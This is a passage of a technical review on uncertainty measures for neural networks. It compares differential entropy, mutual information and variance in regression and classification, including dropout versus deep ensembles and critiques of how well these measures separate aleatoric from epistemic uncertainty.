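For a Gaussian, −ln p(y) equals ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The average of (y − μ)² is σ², so the second term averages ½, and

h = ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πe σ²)

The entropy of a single Gaussian depends on its variance but not on its mean μ. It increases with variance, from 1.419 nats at a variance of 1 to 2.112 nats at a variance of 4. With one forward pass per input, entropy and variance therefore always rank inputs in the same order.

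Unlike the entropy of class probabilities, differential entropy can be negative. A probability is at most 1, so −ln p is never below zero, but a density can exceed 1 if the outcomes lie within a narrow range. The Gaussian formula gives zero at a variance of 0.0585 and negative values below that. For example, a Gaussian prediction of the distance to an object with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −0.884 nats. A negative value means that the outcome is more predictable than one that is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval one unit long, which has an entropy of zero. The entropy falls towards minus infinity as the variance approaches zero.

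### Changing the units

The zero point of the entropy depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring the same distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the standard deviation by 100 and the variance by 10,000. It adds ln 100, or 4.605 nats, to the entropy, which rises from −0.884 to 3.721.

Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, as in classification. Switching to a unit 100 times smaller adds ln 100 to both entropies, so mutual information does not change. Alamri and colleagues state more generally that a change of reference measure shifts log loss and differential entropy equally and does not change the divergence between distributions. A threshold for mutual information therefore works in either unit, but the switch requires multiplying a variance threshold by 10,000 and adding 4.605 to a total entropy threshold.

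Changing the unit shifts every input's entropy by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Converting to a nonlinear scale, such as the logarithm of the distance, can change the ranking. Suppose one object is 100 metres away with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and another is 5 metres away with a standard deviation of 1 metre. In metres, the far object is more uncertain by both variance and entropy. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are about 0.05 and 0.2, so the near object is more uncertain by both measures. Mutual information again stays the same, provided that the existing predictions are converted without retraining the network.

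Images used for depth estimation contain objects at very different distances, so Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, raise the concern that a high variance may only reflect that an object is far away. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, because an error of 1 metre may matter more when the object is close.

### Entropy of a mixture

The average of several Gaussian densities is a mixture, which can have several peaks. Its mean and variance follow from the formulas above, but its entropy has no closed formula, because the integral contains the logarithm of a sum. For a deep ensemble or for dropout passes, one can estimate it by sampling:

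1. Pick one of the T passes at random and draw an outcome y from its Gaussian.
2. Calculate the density of all T Gaussians at y and average them.
3. Take −ln of that average.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

Subtracting the average of the T Gaussian entropies gives the mutual information.

The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so putting the total variance into the Gaussian entropy formula gives a quick upper limit on the predictive entropy. For the photograph, a total variance of 5.25 gives a limit of 2.248 nats. The four separate entropies average 2.104 nats, so the mutual information is at most 0.144 nats.

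Some networks have no formula even for the density of a single pass. Depeweg and colleagues worked with a network that receives an additional random number as input, drawn afresh for each outcome. This allows it to represent noise of almost any shape, such as two separate peaks, but leaves only samples to work with. They used a nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance r_i from each sampled outcome to the closest other one. Short distances mean that the density is high there. For N samples of a single quantity, the standard estimate is

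h ≈ (1/N) Σ_i ln r_i + ln 2(N − 1) + 0.577

Depeweg and colleagues first use a nearest-neighbour method to estimate the total entropy from outcomes drawn with new weights each time. They then fix the weights, draw many outcomes, and estimate the entropy again. Averaging this second estimate over many settings of the weights gives the expected entropy. They prefer nearest neighbours to histograms, which need more tuning, and to smoothed density estimates, which are slower. They warn that estimating entropy remains difficult when the outcome has many dimensions.

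### The limit of ln T

Suppose two passes predict tomorrow's temperature, each with a noise variance of 1. The table shows what happens as their means move apart.

| Means, °C | Between-pass variance | Total variance | Mutual information, nats | Total entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.76 |
| −2 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| −5 and 5 | 25 | 26 | 0.69 | 2.11 |
| −25 and 25 | 625 | 626 | 0.69 | 2.11 |

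Between the last two rows, the total variance rises from 26 to 626, but the entropy does not change. Mutual information measures how much the outcome would reveal about which pass is right. With T equally weighted passes, the uncertainty about the right pass is initially ln T, so the mutual information cannot exceed ln T, or 0.693 nats for two passes. When the means are −5 and 5, the temperature already identifies the pass almost every time, so moving the means further apart adds nothing.

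The limit on mutual information is 1.609 nats for an ensemble of five networks and 3.912 nats for 50 dropout passes. Values from different numbers of passes are therefore hard to compare when the passes disagree strongly. More passes raise the limit, but entropy still grows much more slowly than variance. With infinitely many passes, noise of variance 1 and normally distributed means of variance 625, the mutual information would be ½ ln 626, or 3.22 nats. If the variance of the means were 25, it would be 1.63 nats.

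Whether mutual information reaches its limit depends on the size of the disagreement relative to the noise. Two passes that differ by 10 centimetres reach it if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. When there is little noise, an ensemble's mutual information may be almost the same for a harmless disagreement and a dangerous one, while between-pass variance distinguishes them. Mutual information is more useful for determining whether the passes make distinguishable predictions at all.

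Malinin and colleagues use an alternative without this limit, the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages the divergence over all pairs of passes and has an exact formula for Gaussians. It is never less than the mutual information. If all passes predict the same noise variance, it equals the between-pass variance divided by that noise variance. With a noise variance of 1, it is 25 for the means −5 and 5, and 625 for −25 and 25. It grows as fast as variance but does not depend on the output's unit.

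### Choosing new data points

Depeweg and colleagues compared mutual information with total entropy in active-learning experiments. They used the network with an additional random input and gave it two hidden layers of 20 units. In each of 150 rounds, they used the network to select a batch from a pool of points spread evenly over the possible inputs. They ran each experiment five times.

In the heteroscedastic problem, the outcome is 7 sin x plus noise with a standard deviation of 3|cos(x/2)|. The 750 values of x cluster around −4, 0 and 4. In the bimodal problem, the outcome is either 10 sin x or 10 cos x, with equal probability, plus noise of variance 1. Most of the 750 values of x are on the left of the range. In the third problem, wet-chicken, a simulated agent moves around a square and returns to one side if it goes beyond the opposite edge. The network predicts the agent's next position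 from 7,500 recorded moves.

The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data, where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the density that the network assigned to the true outcome. Higher values are better.

| Problem | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen by total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Heteroscedastic | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 |
| Bimodal | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 |

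The difference of 0.13 in the first row means that the typical density at the true outcome was about 14% higher. In the wet-chicken problem, it was 84% higher. A Gaussian process that assumed Gaussian noise did worse than both on all three problems, scoring −2.09, −2.86 and −3.22.

Total entropy did not reveal the gaps in the heteroscedastic data. According to its formula, the noise is strongest at x = 0, in the middle of a cluster, and vanishes near −3.1 and 3.1, towards the gaps, so the low noise there probably offset the network's higher epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information excludes the noise, and it was highest where the data were sparse.

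In the bimodal problem, total entropy and mutual information both rose to the right, where data were scarce. They were therefore high at similar points, and subtracting the noise entropy brought no gain. The shape of the noise probably contributed to this. The noise entropy is 2.11 nats where the two curves are far apart and the noise forms two separate Gaussians, and 1.42 nats where they cross, near 0.75, and it forms one. Because the noise entropy can vary by only ln 2 and is nearly the same at both ends of the range, it did little to mask the difference in epistemic uncertainty.

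The wet-chicken problem shows that epistemic uncertainty depends on more than the amount of nearby data. The data were scarcest in the bottom right corner of the square, but mutual information was highest in the top right. At the top edge, the agent may suddenly return to the other side, which is harder to learn than how it bounces back at the bottom. Depeweg and colleagues did not test whether choosing points by between-pass variance would have worked as well as using mutual information.

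### Which rules the measures obey

Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) adapted the list of desirable properties for classification measures to regression in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*. In regression, the passes differ in the distribution parameters they predict, which for a Gaussian are the mean and the variance. The table summarises the results, but some entries hold only for common families of distributions, such as the Gaussian.

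| Property | Entropy measures | Variance measures |
|---|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | Only the epistemic one | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero only if all passes agree | Yes | No |
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest when the parameters have infinite variance | No | Yes |
| Aleatoric uncertainty rises with the predicted variance | Yes | Yes |
| Spreading the parameters around the same average always raises epistemic and total uncertainty | No | No |
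| Shifting the parameters of all passes equally leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No | Yes |

Variance has more of these properties, and Bülte and colleagues consider it easier to interpret because it is never negative. Its main fault is that the epistemic part depends only on the predicted means. If two passes predict the same temperature, but one gives a noise variance of 1 and the other 100, the between-pass variance is zero even though their estimates of the forecast's reliability differ. The mutual information reflects this difference and is about 0.43 nats.

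The measures also differ on the last property. Suppose two passes with equal means predict variances of 1 and 2 for one input, and of 11 and 12 for another. The entropy measure of epistemic uncertainty is 0.029 nats for the first input and 0.0005 nats for the second. Bülte and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because the passes are equally far apart and only the noise has increased. But 2 is twice 1, while 12 is only 9% larger than 11, so it is reasonable for a measure to assign less epistemic uncertainty to the second input. Alamri and colleagues' reply about classes also applies here, that requiring equal uncertainty for equal distances favours the geometry of squared loss.

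Some of the entropy results depend on how Bülte and colleagues calculate it. They take the total entropy from a single Gaussian whose parameters are averaged over all passes, rather than from the mixture. For two passes with means −5 and 5 and a variance of 1, their epistemic formula gives 12.5 nats, compared with 0.69 for the mixture, so the upper limit of ln T does not apply to their formula.

The choice also affects the fifth property. With their formula, total entropy stays the same when the parameters spread around a fixed average. With the mixture, it can fall, so an engineer who uses total entropy may see uncertainty go down as the passes' noise estimates diverge. If both passes predict the same mean and a variance of 50.5, the total entropy is 3.38 nats. If they predict the same mean but variances of 1 and 100, the average variance is still 50.5, but the total entropy drops to about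 3.00 nats because the mixture is no longer Gaussian.

Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, object that Bülte and colleagues use variance to define which distribution is more uncertain, which almost guarantees that variance measures will pass. Some distributions, such as the Cauchy, have no finite variance, even though one Cauchy distribution can be more concentrated than another. The objection is strongest for the third and fourth properties, which refer to variance directly. It is weaker against the finding that differential entropy can be negative.

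Goring and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the size of the smallest set of outcomes that contains a chosen share of the probability. For a single temperature forecast with a variance of 1, the set containing 68% of the probability is 2 degrees wide. For two passes at −5 and 5, the set consists of two intervals with a combined width of 4 degrees, as it does for passes at −25 and 25. The measure behaves like entropy in this case but is never negative. In their tests of selective prediction, it performed favourably against variance and differential entropy. However, their definition of aleatoric uncertainty uses the true distribution of outcomes, which a user has to estimate.

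Other recent work derives the measure from a different loss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses the continuous ranked probability score, under which total uncertainty is half the average distance between two independent draws from the mixture. This is 2.78 degrees when the means are −5 and 5, and 12.78 when they are −25 and 25, so it grows roughly in proportion to the disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea to a family of scores, each defined by a kernel, a function the user chooses to set how strongly the measure responds to extreme outcomes.

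### Current practice

These alternatives have not replaced variance in applied work. Wager and colleagues predict properties of permanent magnets using dropout networks with the Gaussian loss. They add the variance of the predicted means to the mean of the predicted variances and report the square root, so the uncertainty has the same unit as the property.

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same calculation for estimating blood pressure from optical pulse signals, with either dropout or a deep ensemble. The guide follows metrology, the science of measurement, in defining uncertainty as a non-negative parameter that describes how widely the possible values are spread. A standard deviation fits this definition, but differential entropy does not, because it can be negative. For classification, the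 guide uses normalised entropy.

The guide also describes a mixture of Gaussians as Gaussian, which is generally wrong, although its formulas for the mean and variance are correct. This error matters when a doctor wants the probability that a patient's blood pressure exceeds a limit. Suppose two networks predict 120 and 150 mmHg, each with a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 140. The combined mean is 135 and the total standard deviation is 15.8. A Gaussian with these values gives a 38% probability of exceeding the limit. The mixture gives 49%, because one network predicts a blood pressure almost certainly above the limit and the other predicts one almost certainly below it.

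## How the sampling method and the number of passes change the numbers

Entropy and variance both summarise the sampled passes, so a poor sample distorts both, usually in the same direction. A sample may be poor because it contains too few passes, or because the method of drawing the weights varies them too much or too little. If every pass for the sphynx happens to use weights that favour "dog", mutual information and between-pass variance are both close to zero, and replacing one with the other doesn't help.

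### Bias from a small number of passes

A few passes lie closer to their own average than to the average of all the passes the method could produce, so their spread looks too small. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of passes, T, gives a variance that is on average 1 − 1/T times the true value. Dividing by T − 1 instead corrects this.

Mutual information has nearly the same bias. Write m_k for the probability of class k averaged over infinitely many passes. If the passes are independent, the average over T of them, q̄_k, misses m_k by a random amount with variance Var(p_k)/T. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, these random misses lower the entropy on average. The expansion that links variance to mutual information gives the size of the drop:

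average of H(q̄) ≈ H(m) − (1/T) × ½ [Var(p₁)/m₁ + … + Var(p_K)/m_K] ≈ H(m) − I/T

With T passes, the estimated predictive entropy is too low by about I/T, where I is the mutual information. Expected entropy is an average over passes, so it doesn't have this bias. Subtracting it from predictive entropy therefore gives a mutual information of about (1 − 1/T) I, which is 20% too low with five passes and 2% too low with 50. Multiplying by T/(T − 1) corrects this. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, apply this factor to mutual information and related measures, which doubles the values for pairs of models. They note that the correction is only approximate because the members of their ensembles are generally not independent draws.

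The sphynx example tests the rule when passes disagree strongly. Suppose half of all possible passes give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01. The true mutual information is 0.637 nats, but the estimate from five passes averages 0.528, which is 17% too low. In one sample out of 16, all five passes give the same probability and the estimate is zero. Multiplying the estimates by 5/4 brings their average close to the true value but leaves the zero estimates at zero.

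If every input gets the same number of passes, the correction multiplies every mutual information by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters for thresholds and for comparing ensembles of different sizes. The bias in predictive entropy varies from input to input. The sphynx and the blocked view should have equal predictive entropy, but with five passes the sphynx's averages 0.584 nats, while the blocked view's stays at 0.693 because its passes never differ.

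A similar problem arises when estimating the entropy of a distribution from N observed outcomes. The estimate is too low by about (m − 1)/2N, where m is the number of possible outcomes. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) credits Miller with the first correction. Passes that each give one class a probability of 1 are equivalent to such observations. The variance of class k is then m_k(1 − m_k), and the formula above gives the same bias, (K − 1)/2T. With a thousand classes and five passes, the approximation is useless because it would give a bias of 99.9 nats, when the maximum entropy is 6.908 nats.

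### How many passes studies use

Smith and Gal, Toure and Stephens, and Ruijs and colleagues used between 20 and 50 passes, while ensembles often have only five members.

Few studies report whether the uncertainty estimate itself has stopped changing as passes are added. Bhat, Pluim and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection*, used ten dropout passes and found that more did not change precision (the share of detected lesions that were real) or recall (the share of real lesions that the network found). Both depend on where the averaged probability exceeds 0.5, and those regions can stabilise long before the spread across passes does. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, ran 300 passes to draw their plots and a million to measure a variance precisely.

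More passes give a more accurate estimate of the spread under the chosen sampling method, but they don't change which networks the method samples. If dropout produces an unrealistic range of networks, the estimate will still reflect that range, however many passes are run.

### Dropout rate and the amount of data

Ian Osband, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2016 that dropout's spread, unlike epistemic uncertainty, does not have to shrink as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki corrected and extended his calculation for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has K units with equal weights, no other inputs, and a single output that adds up the units that dropout leaves on. If r is the dropout rate and ȳ the average of the training values, training with squared error leads to a between-pass variance of

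Var = K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)² ≈ r ȳ² / (K(1 − r))

The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data. For 500 units and an average value of 10, it gives a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 values with a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. They measured variances of 0.058 and 0.076 at a dropout rate of 0.2, and 0.214 and 0.249 at a rate of 0.5. Changing the dropout rate therefore had a much larger effect than making the data ten times as noisy.

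The mean of 3,200 independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1 has a variance of 1/3,200, or about 0.0003, so the formula's 0.050 is 160 times too high. With a standard deviation of 10, the correct variance is 0.031 and the formula's value is only 1.6 times too high. With a hundred times as many measurements, both correct variances would be a hundred times smaller, but dropout's variance would stay at 0.050.

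*Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) reports Osband's conclusion that dropout estimates risk, meaning randomness in the outcome itself, rather than uncertainty. In this example dropout estimates neither, since the noise variance was 1 or 100.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a more general version of the objection and proves that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. For example, if training minimises an average loss, copying every example doesn't change the average, so training leads to the same weights, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. A Bayesian model that treated each copy as a new observation would become more certain. The paper describes the result as somewhat contrived, because nobody collects data by copying it. New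 examples do change the weights and may shrink the spread, but the method doesn't guarantee that it shrinks by the right amount.

The main response has been to let the dropout rate depend on the data too. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) adjusts the rate during training. In one of its experiments, an agent that learned by trial and error became less uncertain as it gathered data. According to the formula, the rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.25% to reduce the variance of 0.050 a hundredfold.

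*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that dropout compressed mutual information into a fairly narrow range. The scores may still be good enough for picking the most informative example from a list, which needs only their order, but the narrow range is a problem for any method that uses their sizes.

### Tuning the rate by search

Another option is to train with many different settings and keep the best. Asgharnezhad and colleagues used three search algorithms to choose settings such as the dropout rate and the number of units, and added predictive entropy to the training loss. One test used an artificial dataset of points in two rings, with three levels of noise. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They also measured "uncertainty accuracy", the share of predictions that were either right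 and certain or wrong and uncertain.

At the highest noise level, the best search reduced the calibration error from 9.5 to 4.5 percentage points and raised uncertainty accuracy from 73.5% to 85.5%. A different search algorithm reached only 8.2 points and 76.5% on the same data, so the results depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. At the lowest noise level, uncertainty accuracy rose by no more than two percentage points. The uncertainty accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test set of 200 points, so this gain is at most about four predictions.

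The added term was meant to raise entropy on wrong predictions and lower it on right ones, but the formula as printed penalises entropy on every example. The results fit the printed formula. With the best search at the highest noise level, average entropy fell for both right and wrong predictions, although the gap between them widened from 0.194 to 0.264 bits. These experiments concern predictive entropy, so they don't show that tuning makes mutual information a better measure of epistemic uncertainty. A tuned rate also has to be tuned again when the dataset grows.

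### Which layers have dropout

Dropout's variance in the formula also grows with the square of the predicted value. If such a network predicted 20 °C, expressing the same temperature as 293 kelvin would multiply the variance by about 215, although changing the units adds no uncertainty about the temperature.

Verdoja and Kyrki found this effect in larger networks too, when dropout came just before the last layer. Nonlinear layers after the dropout can weaken the effect, so they suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when the outputs vary widely in size.

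Giving the last layer a bias, a constant that it adds to its output and that dropout doesn't affect, can even remove the spread altogether. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network with such a bias on noisy data whose average was 0.5 everywhere. Training set all the weights to zero and the bias to 0.5, so every pass gave the same output. Without the bias, the same network had a constant spread that depended on the dropout rate. An engineer comparing the two networks could easily mistake this difference in spread for a difference in how much they had learned.

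### Gaps in the training data

A useful measure of epistemic uncertainty should rise where there are no training examples. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this by fitting models to 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, with a gap in the middle of the training data. They compared a dropout network with a rate of 0.15, a Gaussian process, and a small Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with a slow but more faithful method.

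The predictive spread of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network was small near the training points and much larger in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's spread was about the same everywhere. On a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the training data, the dropout network's variance was also no higher inside the hole than elsewhere, even though the surface oscillated there and the network's errors were large.

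Repeating the one-dimensional experiment with other random starts changed the fitted curve, but the spread stayed flat. Pooling the passes from several starts produced a wider spread in the gap, because separately trained networks make different predictions there. Networks trained without dropout came even closer to the two Bayesian models, so the useful variation came from the random starts. These were small networks on toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are necessary before anyone rejects dropout completely.

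### What random starts vary

Like Smith and Gal, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) say in *Know Your Limits* that separate training has an advantage because ensemble members often reach several solutions, while dropout usually stays near one.

However, ensemble members usually share their training data. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts:

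- Model uncertainty is the error that remains even with the best weights the network could have.
- Procedural variability comes from the random starting weights and the order of the examples.
- Data variability comes from having one particular training set instead of another.

Varying only the random start measures only procedural variability. Suppose that for some input the procedural variance is 2 and the data variance is 3. The spread between ensemble members estimates the procedural variance. Averaging five members divides that variance by five but leaves the data variance unchanged, so the variance of the average is 3 + 2/5 = 3.4. The spread therefore underestimates the ensemble's own uncertainty, even though it measures procedural variability correctly. Huang and colleagues later described this work as a preliminary draft whose assumptions were too restrictive, including the assumption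 that the two parts are uncorrelated, so adding the two variances is an idealisation.

Logistic regression is an extreme case because, with the usual penalty on large weights, its training loss has a single minimum, so every random start ends at the same solution. An ensemble built from different random starts therefore has no spread, even if it was trained on only ten patients. Miller and Blume's finding that a new seed can matter as much as a new training sample suggests that neither source of variation is negligible for neural networks.

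### Liver lesions

The choice between dropout and an ensemble can affect whether any epistemic uncertainty is visible. Bhat and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in CT scans of the liver by classifying each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. They mapped predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information for an example slice. The map of mutual information was almost completely empty with ten dropout passes, but it outlined the lesions with an ensemble of five networks.

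They attribute the difference to training. Dropout passes use subsets of weights that a single training run has adjusted to work together, so their outputs are strongly correlated, while ensemble members learn independently. The placement of dropout may also have contributed. The network compresses an image in stages and then expands it, and dropout acted only at the lowest, most compressed levels. Direct connections in this type of network carry fine detail past those levels, so much of the information about a lesion's outline never went through dropout. The dropout rate was 0.5 for the CT scans, which is not especially low.

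The empty maps were less of a problem than they appear. Bhat and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of the mutual information maps to remove false detections. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.491 to 0.639 with dropout and from 0.518 to 0.661 with the ensemble. Using only features of the detected lesion's shape gave 0.637 and 0.646, so most of the improvement didn't require any measure of uncertainty.

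### Disagreement in large models

The members of an ensemble can also disagree less when each member is itself an average of several networks. Kirsch (2024) showed this in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He divided them into groups and treated each group's average as a single pass. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers fell towards zero and became slightly worse at detecting those photographs.

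Averaging within each group causes this. For the sphynx, the average prediction of twelve networks is usually close to 0.5, so the group averages barely differ. The mutual information between groups would be about 0.04 nats instead of 0.637, while the predictive entropy would stay at 0.693. Almost all the disagreement is now within the groups, where it counts as expected entropy and looks like noise in the data.

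Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work like such a group, because each layer averages over many units. This fits a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks learn the same function from any random start. In his experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones but had lower mutual information on both digits and pictures of clothing. He also extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. He considers this consistent with his explanation but not proof of it. The wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, so lower mutual information doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking.

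Disagreement declines more slowly in large language models. These models classify which token (a word or part of a word) comes next at each step, so the same measures apply. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement mainly by how much combining models reduced their average loss, and mutual information followed a similar trend. In each family of models they studied, disagreement fell by 17% to 37% for every tenfold increase in parameters.

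Part of this decline is justified, because larger models make better predictions. The error that remained after combining the models fell even faster, by an estimated 32% to 53% per tenfold increase, so disagreement reflected a growing share of the total avoidable error. These estimates depend on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which is uncertain. At any model size, disagreement does not show errors that all the members share.

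Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so engineers often train one and branch off copies late in the process. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this removes much of the disagreement between ensemble members. In their smaller models, branching halfway through training would lose about 63% of it, and branching with a tenth left would lose about 82%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves more by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of additional ones, but it reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with late branches that updated all the weights. A low mutual information from such an ensemble may therefore show only that its members shared most of their training.

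### Confident agreement far from the training data

Ulmer and Cinà proved that classifiers can stop responding to how unusual an input is. Their proof covers networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network consists of many linear pieces. If one input feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, keeps growing, the input eventually stays within a single piece, where every logit changes linearly with that feature.

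When the logits are linear in the input, softmax gives one class a probability close to 1 for extreme inputs, unless two classes have exactly the same slope. For example, if the logits are 2x for one class and x for the other, the first class has a probability of 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. As the input becomes more extreme, the uncertainty measures across passes therefore approach fixed values. If every pass favours the same class, predictive entropy, mutual information and between-pass variance all approach zero. If one of five passes favours a different class, predictive entropy and mutual information both approach 0.500 nats.

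The theorem applies when a single feature grows without limit and every logit responds to that feature. It doesn't cover a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, because the photograph's pixels have ordinary values. In experiments with two crescent-shaped clusters of points, however, Ulmer and Cinà found that both dropout and ensembles produced large regions of constant uncertainty beyond the data. An ensemble trained with a method that encourages diversity had fewer of these regions. Regression networks have no softmax, so the predictions from passes with different slopes keep moving apart as the feature grows.

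Passes can also agree on a wrong answer for an input close to the training data. Suppose all four passes give the sphynx a probability of 0.99 for "dog". Mutual information and between-pass variance are zero, and predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, lower than the 0.098 for the ordinary cat. A system that defers the most uncertain pictures would send the ordinary cat to a person before the sphynx. More passes of the same kind would not change this. One remedy that Ulmer and Cinà mention is to add a model of the inputs, which can flag a picture as unlike the training data even when every pass agrees on its label.

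## Whether the measures separate data noise from model ignorance

Researchers disagree about whether the entropy and variance measures separate noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from what the model doesn't know (epistemic uncertainty). The main mathematical objection applies to both measures, and on real images, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty tend to rise and fall together. In experiments that change only the noise or only the amount of training data, mutual information sometimes responds mainly to the amount of data, but expected entropy usually responds to both.

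### Six requirements

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known objection to the entropy measures. Sale and colleagues later checked the variance measures against the paper's six requirements and two more. The table compares the entropy and variance measures on each requirement.

| Requirement | Entropy measures | Variance measures |
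|---|---|---|
| No measure is negative | Met | Met |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all passes agree | Met | Met |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the passes spread evenly over all possible probabilities | Mutual information fails | Between-pass variance fails |
| Moving the passes apart around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty | Total stays the same | Total stays the same |
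| Moving all passes towards equal class probabilities raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | Expected entropy can fail | Met |
| Moving all passes by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Mutual information fails | Met |

Wimmer and colleagues' argument rests mainly on the third requirement, that a learner that knows nothing should have almost only epistemic uncertainty. But when the passes' predicted probabilities for two classes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, expected entropy, which is meant to measure data noise, makes up 72% of the total. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the passes rather than ignorance.

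They also said that mutual information breaks the fourth requirement, a claim that Sale and colleagues later disproved. The example in their text compares passes split between 0.45 and 0.95 with passes spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average changes from 0.7 to 0.5, so the requirement doesn't apply to this comparison.

For the last requirement, they compare passes spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with passes spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. They report a mutual information of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second. Integrating the entropy formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the shift still changes mutual information, but by much less than they report.

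Expected entropy can break the fifth requirement. Suppose three passes give "cat" a probability of 0.3 and a fourth gives it 0.99. Adding 0.009 to each moves the average from 0.473 to 0.482, which is closer to 0.5, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. Expected entropy instead falls from 0.472 to 0.466 nats, because the fourth probability is now even closer to 1, where entropy drops steeply. Within-pass variance rises slightly, from 0.1600 to 0.1604.

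### The ceiling

Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy, the measure used for data noise, and mutual information, the measure used for epistemic uncertainty. With K classes, this sum cannot exceed ln K, so the higher the expected entropy, the lower the maximum possible mutual information. When expected entropy is ln K, mutual information must be zero.

Suppose that the people who label pictures like the sphynx write down the wrong animal 30% of the time, and that every pass allows for this. A pass that gave "cat" a probability of 0.99 now gives it 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, and a pass that gave it 0.01 now gives it 0.304. The passes disagree about the animal as completely as before, but the measures change:

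| Wrong labels | Expected entropy, nats | Mutual information, nats | Between-pass variance, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.480 |
| 10% | 0.342 | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| 30% | 0.614 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Variance has the same problem in classification, because total predictive variance is also the sum of its two parts and also has a maximum, 1 − 1/K. In a 2023 preprint, Sale and colleagues described the ceiling as a key criticism of the entropy measures and proposed variance to overcome those measures' drawbacks. The noise can grow without reducing the between-pass variance only in regression, where variance has no upper limit.

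Whether the fall is a fault depends on the use. The network learns nothing about the animal from a label that is wrong half the time, so someone choosing pictures to label should skip this picture. But the fall would mislead someone deciding whether to show the picture to an expert, since the expert could name the animal at once.

De Jong and colleagues show the effect with a small dropout network trained on artificial points from two classes that overlap more towards the right. Mutual information is high to the left of the training points, as it should be for unfamiliar inputs. It stays low to the right, where the inputs are also unfamiliar but expected entropy is high.

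The ceiling also causes a problem at the start of training. Wimmer and colleagues argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should then both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, however noisy the labels are. The difference could at best be a lower limit on the noise, so they doubt that ideal measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would sum to total uncertainty.

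Expected entropy is not a reliable upper or lower bound on data noise. If nothing is known about a coin's bias, the entropy of a toss could be anywhere from 0 to 0.693 nats. Expected entropy gives 0.5 nats, which suggests more knowledge of the coin than there is.

### What happened in trained networks

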